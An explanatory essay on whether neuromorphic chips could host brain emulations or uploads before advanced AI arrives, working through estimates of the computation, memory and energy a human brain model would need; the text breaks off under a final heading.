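# Could neuromorphic hardware support large populations of digital minds or uploads before advanced AI arrives?

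## What neuromorphic chips and brain emulations are, and what is being asked

Neuromorphic chips are computer chips that copy features of the brain's organisation. Their units keep their own memory and send one another brief pulses only when there is something to signal. In whole brain emulation, a proposed technology, researchers would scan a brain in fine detail and build a computer model that reproduces its internal workings closely enough to behave as the brain did. The two subjects have separate histories and mostly separate researchers, but some people speculate about combining them. If brain-like chips become as energy-efficient as brains, then emulated people, or other minds with a brain-like design, might run on little energy and in very large numbers, perhaps from the 2040s and perhaps before conventional AI reaches human ability.

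### The brain in outline

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other neurons and sends out its own. Incoming signals push the voltage across its membrane up or down. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the cell fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond, which runs down a fibre called the axon. The axon meets other neurons at synapses, where the spike usually releases a chemical that makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. The size of this effect depends on the strength of the synapse. Synapses change in strength with use, and they also grow and disappear. Neuroscientists call these changes plasticity. Learning and lasting memory depend on plasticity, so a brain model whose synapses couldn't change would form no lasting new memories.

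The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, put 69 billion of them in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the head that takes up a tenth of the brain's volume, and 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the total to four male brains, which support an average anywhere between 73 and 99 billion. The only other count he could find, from five elderly women, gives 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has explained the gap. This uncertainty hardly matters for modelling a brain, because the computing resources a model needs depend more on the number of synapses, which is uncertain by a factor of ten. Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion (10^14 to 10^15), or very roughly 1,000 to 12,000 per neuron. The best measurement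 they cite is 164 trillion, give or take 17%, for the neocortex alone, so the bottom of the range is probably too low for a whole brain.

Most neurons in the brain are quiet most of the time. In recordings from human cortex and hippocampus, mostly from hospital patients, neurons often average 0.5 to 4 spikes per second, though some cortical neurons reach 10 to 20 or more during a task. The whole brain runs on about 20 watts, which *How does the brain do more with less energy?* (Wang, 2026) contrasts with the enormous energy demands of AI.

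### One spike, two machines

Suppose a GPU, the graphics processor on which most current AI runs, simulates a network of spiking neurons in ticks of, say, one millisecond. The neurons' voltages and synaptic strengths sit mostly in memory chips beside the processor. When a neuron fires, its entry in a long list changes from 0 to 1. At the next tick, the processor fetches the list and the table of synaptic strengths, multiplies them, adds the results to the receiving neurons' voltages and writes the new voltages back to memory. This delivers the spike, but the processor also multiplies the zeros of all the silent neurons. If a neuron fires 4 times per second, its outgoing synapses carry a spike in one tick out of 250; at half a spike per second, they do so in one out of 2,000.

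A programmer can skip many of the zeros, but doing so loses some of the regularity that makes GPUs fast. The chip must still fetch data from memory, which takes far more energy than the arithmetic. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026) repeats an estimate by Dally and colleagues that adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules and fetching them from memory about 1.3 nanojoules, some 64,000 times as much. Conventional AI reduces the energy used per request by fetching a number once and using it for many requests at the same time. A model of a single brain allows much less of this reuse.

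A typical digital neuromorphic chip stores its neurons' voltages and synaptic strengths in small memories next to the circuits that update them. When a neuron's voltage crosses its threshold, the chip sends a short message, containing little more than the neuron's address, over its internal network. Routers carry the message to the parts of the chip that hold the receiving neurons. Each part looks up the address in its own table and adds the stored synaptic strengths to the receiving neurons' voltages. Neurons that stay below their threshold send no messages. Many such chips can also adjust a synapse using only the activity of the two neurons it connects, whereas backpropagation, the standard training method for AI, sends error signals back through the entire network.

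*Neuromorphic computing at scale* (Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues, 2025) lists memory beside computation, sparse spikes and local learning among the advantages of neuromorphic systems over AI accelerators. It also concedes that these features are not a magical solution, and that engineers could achieve the same efficiency gains from the top down, without looking at brains. Designers of conventional chips can also bring memory closer to computation, so the neuromorphic advantage may shrink. The gains depend on sparsity too, because sending a separate message for each spike would be inefficient in a network where most neurons fired at most time steps. The field has not yet had what the paper calls its "AlexNet moment", a reference to the 2012 image-recognition network that ran on just two GPUs and set off the growth of deep learning.

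### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computer science, where it means running one machine's software by reproducing that machine's inner functions on another. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, carried it over to brains. A simulation, in their usage, matches what a system does. An emulation matches it by reproducing the internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. In symbols, a system has a state x that changes under inputs I by a rule f, and the state gives rise to outputs O by a rule g:

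x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with rules F and G, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it gets the same inputs and starts from a matching state. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f once the states have been relabelled one for one. Applied strictly, these definitions would rule out brains, because their dynamics are very plausibly chaotic and two runs from almost the same start would drift apart. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors stay below the brain's own noise, so that the emulation does something the original might well have done.

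Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the distinction and illustrate it with a large language model trained on someone's diary. Such a model could reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, and a great many different brains could have produced the same text. So a chatbot that can pass for a dead relative isn't evidence that uploading is near.

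The "chosen level of detail" determines what an emulation can leave out. An emulator of an old computer can track the bits and ignore the electric currents because the currents affect the computation only through the bits. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that brains also have a level below which a summary can replace the detail without changing what happens above, and they accept that emulation is infeasible if there is none. Where that level lies is an open empirical question. It may lie at neurons and synapses, or the model may also need glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones, or the diffusion of signalling molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the neurons. Their minimum requirements for a "minimal brain emulation" cover such matters as wiring, cell types and plasticity, but a model can meet all of these and still be inaccurate.

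### Four things that get run together

An upload is an emulation of one particular person, with that person's memories and character. A generic brain model is also an emulation, but its builders pool data from many brains, so it does not reproduce any particular person. It succeeds if it shows the full range of human behaviour and learning ability. Sandberg and Bostrom treat the two as separate achievements and rank the upload higher. They also require very different data. Pooled statistics may be enough to show how a type of neuron usually connects, but an upload needs the connections formed over one person's life, which pooling averages away.

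Neuromorphic AI borrows the brain's design principles without copying any particular brain. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, says it requires more conceptual understanding than emulation but less knowledge of details. He places the generic brain model somewhere between neuromorphic AI and the upload. Conventional AI is what companies now train on GPUs, without aiming to resemble a brain. The boundary between conventional and neuromorphic AI is blurred. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes neuromorphic AI as having elements "cribbed from biology", but the brain features he mentions, such as neural networks and reinforcement learning, are already used in conventional AI. In practice, neuromorphic AI differs by using spikes, local learning and, usually,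 neuromorphic chips.

"Neuromorphic" can describe either hardware or the design of software, which causes much confusion. An upload could run on GPUs, and a neuromorphic chip can run a program that only detects keywords in speech and has no real claim to a mind. Better chips would make an upload cheaper to run, but people would still have to work out how to make one.

None of the four is by definition a digital mind, if a digital mind is a computer system capable of subjective experience. Sandberg and Bostrom list having the original's conscious states and being the same person as the original as separate success criteria, but decline to examine either. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) makes only the behavioural point that an upload must act as if it feels, so many people will believe that it does. That may be enough to predict how people would treat uploads, but it doesn't establish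 whether an upload would be someone who can be treated well or badly.

### Where the expectation came from

Carver Mead's 1990 paper *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* gave the field its name and its energy argument. Mead calculated that the best digital technology he could foresee would need 10 megawatts to process information at the rate of one human brain. He argued that engineers were using transistors wastefully. Most of the energy went into charging wires, and a single operation switched about 10,000 transistors. He proposed using the physics of the device to do the arithmetic instead. In a silicon retina built by his colleague Misha Mahowald, a grid of resistive links averages the light over neighbouring points, and each pixel outputs the difference between its own reading and that average, without a program to calculate it. Digital chips have since become far more efficient than Mead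 foresaw, but researchers still contrast their energy use with the brain's.

In a 1994 essay, the economist Hanson considered how a large population of uploads could arise. The essay supposes that AI proves so hard that computers match the brain's power well before anyone can program them to think. With a good model of the brain's smallest parts, people might then "port" its software to a computer, much as a programmer can move a program to a new machine without understanding it. Since a copy of a trained worker is ready to work at once, the number of uploads could grow as fast as factories could build brains and bodies for them. Hanson later expanded the scenario into a book, *The Age of Em*. Eth points out that the book assumes emulation arrives long before other human-level AI would have.

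The 2008 roadmap, which grew out of a workshop in Oxford the year before, divided emulation into scanning a brain, interpreting the scan and simulating the result. It also estimated the computing power each level of detail would need. LessWrong's wiki entry *Whole Brain Emulation* summarizes the roadmap as concluding that emulation is possible before mid-century if technology trends hold and the work is funded. Bostrom's 2014 article lists emulation as one of five routes to superintelligence, meaning intellect far beyond the human. The others are brain-inspired AI, AI from mathematical first principles, brute computing force, and the enhancement of human brains. Bostrom thought emulation would need very advanced technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough, and that work towards it would probably lead to neuromorphic AI before it produced even a crude emulation.

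Mead wrote about chips, not about copying people. Hanson's worked example uses nanomechanical computers, and Bostrom's article requires only a sufficiently large supercomputer. Sandberg and Bostrom do mention neuromorphic engineering, but as a field that partial results from brain emulation could help. The idea that neuromorphic chips in particular will house uploads combines these separate arguments, and evidence for one does not support the others.

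### What would have to be true

The answer to the title question is yes only if people learn how to build such a mind, and have the hardware and power to run a great many of them, before advanced AI arrives. Advanced AI here means AI that matches or beats people at most cognitive work. People who favour the idea tend to argue for the hardware part, where the trends are easiest to plot.

Knowing how to build a digital mind means different things for uploads and for neuromorphic AI. For uploads, the evidence is what scanning can capture, how much it costs, and how well existing brain models reproduce the animals they copy. Zanichelli and colleagues judge that these models are still severely short of data, which no chip can supply. For neuromorphic AI, the evidence comes from experiments on whether systems built on brain-like principles learn as well as conventional ones. Both also raise the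 question of whether the result has experiences. The evidence on that consists of rival theories of consciousness, and the hardware matters in some of them.

Capacity is more a matter of calculation. It depends on how many operations per second a brain model needs, how much energy each operation takes at the physical limit and with present engineering, the measured performance of neuromorphic machines, and how many chips and power stations the world can build. Raw speed may be the wrong measure, because Zanichelli and colleagues find that the main hardware bottlenecks for models on the scale of a mammal's brain are memory capacity and the bandwidth of the links between processors. Neuromorphic designs aim to reduce the traffic between memory and processor, which is a reason to take them seriously here. Capacity also matters only once there is a digital mind to copy.

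The answer depends on when brain emulation and advanced AI are each likely to arrive, and the two timelines are not independent. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* says people will likely be able to emulate brains this century, unless other forms of AI come first and change the trajectory. Eth lists computing hardware among the main requirements for all three of his routes to human-level AI, so a cheaper chip would not necessarily favour emulation over other routes. If Bostrom is right about the spillover, neuroscience done to develop uploads could also make advanced AI arrive sooner.

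## How much computation a human brain model needs

The 2008 roadmap alone contains estimates from 10^15 to 10^43 FLOP/s for running a human brain model in real time. FLOP/s stands for floating-point operations per second, where an operation is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Most estimates multiply three numbers: how many parts the model has, how many operations it takes to update one part, and how many times per second each part needs updating. The estimates differ mostly because people disagree about what the parts are and how often they need updating.

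### The roadmap's levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom arranged possible models into eleven levels, adapting a scheme that John Fiala presented at the Oxford workshop. They could not quantify the two coarsest levels, which describe mental modules and the connections between brain regions, or the finest, which describes quantum states. In their calculations for the other eight, which follow, a "compartment" is a small section of a neuron that the model treats as having a single voltage.

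| Level | What the model adds | Parts | Operations per part per step | Steps per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 |
| 4 | Single neurons, spikes, synapse states | 10^15 synapses | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 |
| 5 | Voltages, ion channels and currents within each neuron | 10^15 compartments | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 |
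| 6 | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10^18 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 |
| 7 | Proteins and gene expression | 10^19 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10^20 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^27 |
| 9 | Where in the cell the complexes are | 10^21 | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10^25 | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 |

Carlsmith (2020) pointed out in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* that the roadmap's level 4 row contains an error, since its inputs multiply to 10^19. In a later summary, Zanichelli and colleagues give the roadmap's range as 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, which omits the single-molecule row. They also give its highest storage figure as 1.12×10^28 bits, repeating an error in one of the roadmap's appendices. That entry assumes 10^11 neurons with 10^4 compartments each and 14 one-byte values per compartment, which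 comes to 1.12×10^17 bits, or 14 petabytes. The appendix therefore overstates the storage by a factor of a hundred billion, which makes an expensive requirement look impossible to meet.

In an informal poll, participants at the workshop roughly agreed that emulation would need a level between 4 and 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9, though mature ones could mostly run at level 4 or 5. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum for capturing what is specific to one person's brain, and that level 6 or finer was more likely to be needed. The participants were a small group already interested in emulation, yet their estimates still span a factor of ten million in computing power.

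Sandberg and Bostrom did not worry much about factors of ten in the computing power required, because computers were improving fast enough that each one would delay emulation by only about five years. At that rate, the gap between levels 4 and 6 would add about 35 years. They also noted that a finer model takes far more computing power but less understanding, since the behaviour of molecules is better known than the rules by which whole brain regions process information. The first emulations might therefore need much more computing power than later ones, whose builders would have learned what they can leave out.

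### Matching the brain's abilities without copying it

Carlsmith's figure of about 10^15 FLOP/s, probably the most cited estimate of its kind, is for the computing power that would be enough to perform any cognitive task a human brain can, given the right software, not to model the brain itself. He compares the problem to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs when the only existing bridge is made of steel. Studying the steel bridge can suggest a number of bricks that would be enough, but the new bridge doesn't have to resemble it, and the minimum could be much lower. He explicitly leaves out whether the system would be conscious or the same person as anyone.

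Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods. He relies most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which counts the signals that brain cells send one another:

synapses × spikes per second × operations per spike at each synapse

Carlsmith assumes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which means 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses every second. This firing rate is lower than many recordings suggest. He prefers it partly because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells, and partly because the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated from the energy each spike uses that neurons in the cortex can sustain an average of only about 0.16 spikes per second. Using assumptions that all understate the energy needed raises this to just 0.94. If the true average were 10 per second, Carlsmith's upper figure would be ten times higher.

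Carlsmith's low estimate allows one operation per arriving spike, enough to add the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. His high estimate allows 100, enough to trace how a spike's effect builds up and fades over some 20 milliseconds, with some room for processes he may have missed. The resulting range is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

The model must also compute when each neuron fires. Carlsmith cites figures of 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron for the simplest spiking models and about a million for a model with realistic ion channels. For 10^11 neurons, the total is between about 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP/s, which doesn't change the range much. The largest uncertainty is in the dendrites, the branching fibres on which a neuron receives most of its signals, because they can combine signals in complicated ways before these reach the cell body. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained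 an artificial neural network to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron, and needed seven layers to do it well. Running such a network for every neuron in the brain would take about 2×10^21 FLOP/s. When they removed the effects of a single type of receptor from the simulated neuron, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

Carlsmith treats this as a warning but not as strong evidence, because a more thorough search might find a smaller network. He also points out that needing a large computer to predict something doesn't show that the thing itself can do what the computer does. For example, a supercomputer is useful for predicting hurricanes, but a hurricane can't perform a supercomputer's tasks.

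He gives less weight to the other methods. One is to take a part of the brain whose function machines can already approximate, such as the retina, and scale up the computation they need to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec got 10^14 calculations per second this way, but the retina may not be typical of the brain. Another method uses the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set an upper limit. The last compares how much information moves around in brains and in computers. The research group AI Impacts used it to estimate 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s.

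Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, and that the chance of needing more than 10^21 FLOP/s is below 10%. These estimates are useful for neuromorphic AI, which only has to perform well. The 10^15 figure is not an estimate of what an upload would need, because an upload has to preserve the workings of a particular brain, including any that are wasteful or irrelevant to most tasks.

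### Two models of a whole brain

Zanichelli and colleagues did count operations for copying. They chose two models to bracket much of current practice. The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, in which the voltage u of the whole cell follows one equation:

τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R·I

Here u is the membrane voltage, I is the incoming current, R is the membrane's resistance, and τ sets how quickly u leaks back to its resting value u_rest. When u reaches a threshold, the model records a spike and resets u. This takes 4 to 40 operations per neuron per millisecond. For 86 billion neurons, that is at most 3.4×10^15 FLOP/s, before counting synapses. The synapses in this model have fixed strengths, and each spike produces a current that rises and falls along a set curve.

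The more complex model uses Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, whose equations track separate flows of sodium and potassium through channels that open and close as the voltage changes. Each neuron has five linked compartments, so its dendrites can do some processing of their own. The synapses follow the Tsodyks-Markram model, in which every spike uses up part of a limited stock of transmitter and the stock then recovers. These synapses can respond more weakly or more strongly to the last spike in a rapid burst than to the first.

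The model advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 per second. At each step a neuron takes 345 operations and a synapse 8. The full sum is:

- neurons: 8.6×10^10 × 3.45×10^6 FLOP/s ≈ 3×10^17 FLOP/s
- synapses: 1.7×10^14 × 8×10^4 FLOP/s ≈ 1.36×10^19 FLOP/s
- total: about 1.4×10^19 FLOP/s

Simulating a neuron takes 43 times as much computation as simulating a synapse, but there are about 2,000 synapses for every neuron, so synapses account for 98% of the total.

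This model corresponds roughly to level 5 of the roadmap, for which Sandberg and Bostrom estimated 10^22, about 700 times as high. Most of the difference comes from the number of compartments. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10^15, or 10,000 per neuron, while the newer model has five per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues cite Carlsmith for the view that two to five compartments are enough in many situations. Carlsmith relied mainly on the opinions of several experts he had interviewed, and he had asked them about performing tasks, not about copying a brain. The drop from 10^22 to 10^19 is therefore not a measured result. Zanichelli and colleagues say that an accurate model could need hundreds of compartments per neuron, or something even more complex.

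### Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives

The calculation above is clock-driven: the computer updates every synapse 10,000 times per second, although at an average firing rate of one spike per second almost none of those updates has a new spike to deal with. An event-driven simulation leaves a synapse alone until a spike reaches it. This works because a Tsodyks-Markram synapse behaves predictably in between. Each of its three variables returns exponentially towards a resting value, so if a variable stood at x just after the last spike, then after a gap of Δt it stands at

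x_rest + (x − x_rest)·e^(−Δt/τ)

The computer can jump straight to the answer and skip the thousands of small steps. Three such calculations take about 75 operations. Applying the new spike, passing the effect on to the receiving neuron and looking up addresses bring the total to roughly 100 per spike. At one spike per second, the sum becomes:

| | Clock-driven (FLOP/s) | Event-driven at 1 spike per second (FLOP/s) |
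|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 2.97×10^17 | 2.97×10^17 |
| Synapses | 1.36×10^19 | 0.17×10^17 |
| Total | 1.39×10^19 | 3.14×10^17 |

The computation needed for synapses falls by a factor of 800, and the total falls by a factor of 44. Neurons now make up 95% of the total, because a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron's voltage keeps changing whether or not it fires, and its equations have no shortcut like the one for synapses. Raising the firing rate to 4 spikes per second increases the total to only 3.7×10^17, and synapses would need as much computation as neurons only at around 17 spikes per second.

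If the Hodgkin-Huxley neurons still run on a clock, with this much computation per neuron, the total would fall by a factor of 47 at most, even if the synapses needed no computation. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the saving in this case as several orders of magnitude, which is too large. Larger savings require neuron models that need less computation, such as integrate-and-fire neurons, whose simple equation does have an exact solution between inputs.

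Event-driven updating also explains much of the gap between Carlsmith's estimate and the clock-driven model's 1.4×10^19 FLOP/s. Carlsmith already assumes that a synapse needs no computation while no spike is arriving. The synapses of the more complex model need 1.7×10^16 FLOP/s when counted his way, which is within his range.

This is the strongest technical argument for neuromorphic designs, which are typically event-driven. But the saving comes from the simulation method, which conventional computers can also use. Carlsmith mentions a 2009 brain simulation by Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, run on an IBM supercomputer, that updated neurons every millisecond but synapses only when spikes arrived. Some GPU software, such as the simulation package BrainPy, also supports event-driven operations, though this is still uncommon. So it would be wrong to credit neuromorphic chips with the whole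 factor of 44 over GPUs. Their advantage is that they handle irregular events with less overhead, and the size of that advantage can only be determined by measuring real machines.

The advantage also shrinks as more neurons fire. Based on arithmetic alone, event-driven synapses would keep the advantage up to 800 spikes per second, a rate few neurons ever reach. But the machine must also queue, route and look up every spike, and Zanichelli and colleagues warn that this extra work could cancel the advantage in large, densely connected networks with high firing rates.

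More realistic neuron models weaken the argument further. With 100 compartments per neuron and the same amount of computation per compartment, the neurons alone would require about 6×10^18 FLOP/s, and event-driven synapses would reduce the whole model's computation only about threefold. This feature of neuromorphic hardware therefore helps least if an emulation requires highly detailed neurons.

### Why memory becomes the bottleneck

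A synapse needs no arithmetic while it waits for a spike, but the machine must still store its state. If each synapse takes four 32-bit numbers, or 16 bytes, then 1.7×10^14 synapses take 2.7 petabytes. A clock-driven simulation reads all of that 10,000 times per second, or 27 exabytes (2.7×10^19 bytes) per second, not counting writes. An event-driven simulation at one spike per second reads each synapse once per second, which reduces the traffic to 2.7 petabytes per second but requires the same amount of storage.

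El Capitan, an American supercomputer, would run out of memory before it ran out of computing power. It can perform 1.74×10^18 FLOP/s and has about 5.4 petabytes of fast memory. In theory, it could do the arithmetic for five event-driven copies of the more complex model but store the synapses of only two. Memory is also the tighter limit for a mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain needs around 10^14 FLOP/s, which a single recent GPU can provide, and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, but the most memory on any such GPU they mention is 288 gigabytes.

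Sandberg and Bostrom had expected the opposite. They estimated that level 4 would need 8 petabytes of memory and level 5 would need 10, thought large computers would have this much within the foreseeable future, and called real-time processing the more serious problem. Since then, processing has improved much faster than memory. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, while the rate at which chips can read memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, those rates compound to factors of about 59,000, 110 and 29. Memory capacity has also lagged. El Capitan is about 42,000 times as fast as Japan's Earth Simulator was in 2004 but has only 540 times as much memory.

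Most of the estimates Carlsmith collected put the precision of a synapse's strength between one and five bits, so one byte per strength may be plenty. The addresses that record which neurons are connected are harder to compress. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, and half of the roadmap's budget of 8 bytes per synapse is for recording connections. Izhikevich's 2005 simulation with 10^15 synapses generated its connections from a rule whenever it needed them, instead of storing them. Sandberg and Bostrom considered this method unsuitable for emulation, and it clearly is for an upload, because no short rule will regenerate one person's connections.

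The memory layout of neuromorphic chips helps with data traffic but doesn't reduce the number of bytes to be stored. A machine with too little memory per chip needs more chips, which must exchange spikes over the connections between them, the slowest-improving part of the hardware. Zanichelli and colleagues give no figure for this traffic between chips. It depends on how a builder divides the brain model among the chips, and working that out would require an accurate connectome.

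### What the counts leave out

Neither of the 2025 models includes long-term plasticity, so neither could form lasting new memories. How much computation plasticity would add depends on how it works. Under one common rule, a synapse strengthens when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens when the order is reversed. A computer can apply this rule when spikes occur, so at one spike per second per synapse, another hundred operations per spike would add only about 1.7×10^16 FLOP/s. Other models tie the change to calcium levels inside the synapse, which rise and fall continuously. If a simulation had to track calcium at every time step, it would have to update idle synapses too, losing most of the computation saved by updating synapses only when spikes occur. Either kind of rule requires more memory per synapse, and doubling it to 32 bytes would make a single brain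 fill El Capitan's memory.

The models also omit glia, which are about as numerous as neurons, and neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that alter the behaviour of many neurons at once. Carlsmith considers it plausible, but not settled, that such processes matter for what the brain can do without adding much computation. An emulation would also need a simulated body and surroundings, which Sandberg and Bostrom estimate would take a few hundred trillion FLOP/s, around a thousandth of the event-driven total. Fitting a model to data before running it could take far more computation, but Zanichelli and colleagues found no reliable way to estimate how much.

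Counting operations shows which part of a given model needs the most computation, and it can rule some models out. Emulating a brain molecule by molecule would take 10^43 FLOP/s, which is beyond any foreseeable computer, neuromorphic or not. Counting can also show that a machine is fast enough for a given model, provided that memory and communication keep up, but not that the model is good enough. For example, the worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a single GPU has more than enough speed and memory for either kind of model of them. Researchers have had a map of the worm's connections since 1986, yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

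## The energy argument: the brain's 20 watts and the limits of physics

Because the brain needs so little power, some people expect computers will have to become more like brains. They argue that demand for computing will outgrow the energy available for it, that conventional chips are near the end of their efficiency gains, and that the brain's efficiency comes from its organisation. If all three claims are true, companies that want a great deal of AI will eventually have to copy that organisation, and the resulting hardware would suit emulations too.

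Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026) make a recent version of the argument in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*. They cite a projection that by about 2035 the world will use 10^20 joules a year just to move bits, and that a decade later this will approach the world's annual energy production of about 10^21 joules. Rising prices would slow demand long before then, so the projection is better evidence of pressure for efficiency than of any particular way to achieve it.

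Katti and colleagues also put the energy floor for CMOS, the standard chip technology, at around 100 femtojoules (10^-13 joules) per operation, which the best chips are approaching. That floor looks too high, because their own table lists Intel's neuromorphic chip Loihi 2, also a CMOS chip, at 15 trillion operations per joule, or 67 femtojoules each. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) estimates that CMOS could reach 4.7×10^15 operations per joule on 4-bit numbers, or about 0.2 femtojoules each. That would be about 200 times more efficient than the chips of 2023, and the estimate is meant to be accurate to within a factor of ten. At that efficiency, the arithmetic for the event-driven human brain model described above would take about 67 watts, though 4-bit numbers are probably too imprecise for its neuron equations. Conventional chips may therefore have a lot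 of room to improve.

### Landauer's limit

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. A memory cell that might hold either 0 or 1 has two possible states. Resetting it to 0 leaves only one, which lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least as much entropy, so at temperature T they must absorb heat of at least

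E = kT ln 2

At body temperature, 310 kelvin, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3×10^-21 joules. This limit doesn't apply to moving information or calculating with it. In principle, a "reversible" computer that never discarded information could use less energy, but it isn't clear that anyone can build a practical one.

A supply of 20 watts is enough to erase at most 7×10^21 bits per second. Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy uses this kind of calculation to derive an upper limit on the brain's computation from its energy supply. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), the physicist David Wolpert thought that anyone who believes the brain's computation takes much more than 10^22 FLOP/s would have to answer this argument. He also expected the method to give large overestimates, because a neuron uses very complicated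 machinery to send a single bit along its axon. The bound doesn't apply to emulation, because a computer may need thousands of operations to predict the motion of a few molecules, even if the molecules erase no information as they move.

### The brain's energy per synaptic event

If the brain has 1.7×10^14 synapses and its neurons fire once per second on average, 1.7×10^14 spikes arrive at synapses every second. The energy per arrival is

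20 W ÷ (1.7×10^14 per second) ≈ 1.2×10^-13 J

which is about 40 million times Landauer's limit. The ratio is smaller if only part of the brain's energy counts. Katti and colleagues say that the cortex's grey matter uses about 3 watts, with some 1.67 watts going to communication and only 0.05 to computation. Spread over the neocortex's 164 trillion synapses, the computation alone would cost about 100,000 times the limit per event.

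A synapse does more than erase one bit, so neither ratio by itself shows that the brain is very wasteful. For one thing, a synapse has to work despite the random jostling of molecules. In a simple switch, an energy barrier E keeps 0 and 1 apart, and heat pushes the switch over the barrier with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT). At room temperature, a barrier of 0.1 electronvolts (1.6×10^-20 joules) fails about one time in 50, and a barrier of 1 electronvolt about once in 10^17. A switch with the higher barrier therefore uses over 50 times Landauer's limit if it turns the whole barrier energy into heat each time it operates.

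Precision takes even more energy. A synapse scales the incoming signal by its own strength, which is closer to multiplication than to erasing a bit. Suppose the size of the result depends on how many ions cross the membrane. If N ions cross on average, the number varies randomly by about √N, so the number of levels the receiving cell can distinguish grows as √N. Distinguishing 256 levels, or 8 bits, takes about 65,000 ions, and each extra bit quadruples that number.

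Jacob Cannell made this calculation in *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. He rounds the number up to 100,000 charge carriers at 0.1 electronvolts each, which is 1.6×10^-15 joules, or about half a million times Landauer's limit. The brain uses only about 70 times this minimum per synaptic event, and the minimum doesn't include any energy for wiring.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of 8-bit precision. Most of the estimates Carlsmith collected are 5 bits or fewer. At 5 bits, a synapse needs only about 1,000 ions, so the minimum energy is about 60 times lower and the brain looks correspondingly more wasteful. Cannell chose 8 bits partly because AI research suggests that learning needs 5 to 8. He also argues that the most precise synapses account for most of the energy, even if most synapses are less precise.

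### Cannell's case for brain-like hardware

Cannell puts the energy needed to send a bit along an ordinary wire at about 10^-19 joules per nanometre, or 100 femtojoules per millimetre. Very low voltages and elaborate error correction could reduce this to about 10 femtojoules per millimetre. He estimates that the brain has about a million kilometres of axons and dendrites, carrying an average of 10 bits per second, so its wiring needs at least 0.1 to 1 watt. He gives the same minimum for the synapses. He assumes that the brain has about 10 watts available, and concludes that it is within a factor of ten or so of the limit for a device of its size and type.

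On this view, the brain is slow because running slowly saves energy. Neurons signal about a million times more slowly than chips switch. Cannell calculates that a brain-like device would use 10 watts at the brain's speed, 10 kilowatts at a thousand times that speed and 10 megawatts at a million times that speed.

GPUs spend most of their energy moving data. Reading 10^15 bits of synaptic data from memory chips 3 centimetres away takes about 3 kilojoules, so reading it 100 times per second takes 300 kilowatts. The brain sends only the neurons' outputs over such distances, which is about 10,000 times less data. Cannell estimates that about 1,000 GPUs could hold one brain-sized model and run 1,000 copies of it at human speed, using about a kilowatt per copy, by reusing each number they fetch from memory across the copies. Running 1,000 different minds would lose this saving, but neuromorphic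 hardware would not depend on it. This matters more for uploads than for other AI, because different people have different synapses, and even copies of one person would come to differ as they learned.

Serial processors have already stopped getting much faster, and Cannell expects GPUs to do the same once the energy per operation stops falling. He thinks that only designs that merge memory and processing can improve much further after that, and that competition will push AI onto them. He calls all such designs "neuromorphic", so a chip that doesn't use spiking neurons could fulfil his prediction.

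Cannell also expects the first human-level AI to run on GPUs, and advanced neuromorphic hardware to come afterwards. So even if his energy argument is right, it doesn't support the idea that neuromorphic minds will arrive before advanced AI.

### Disputes over wires and switches

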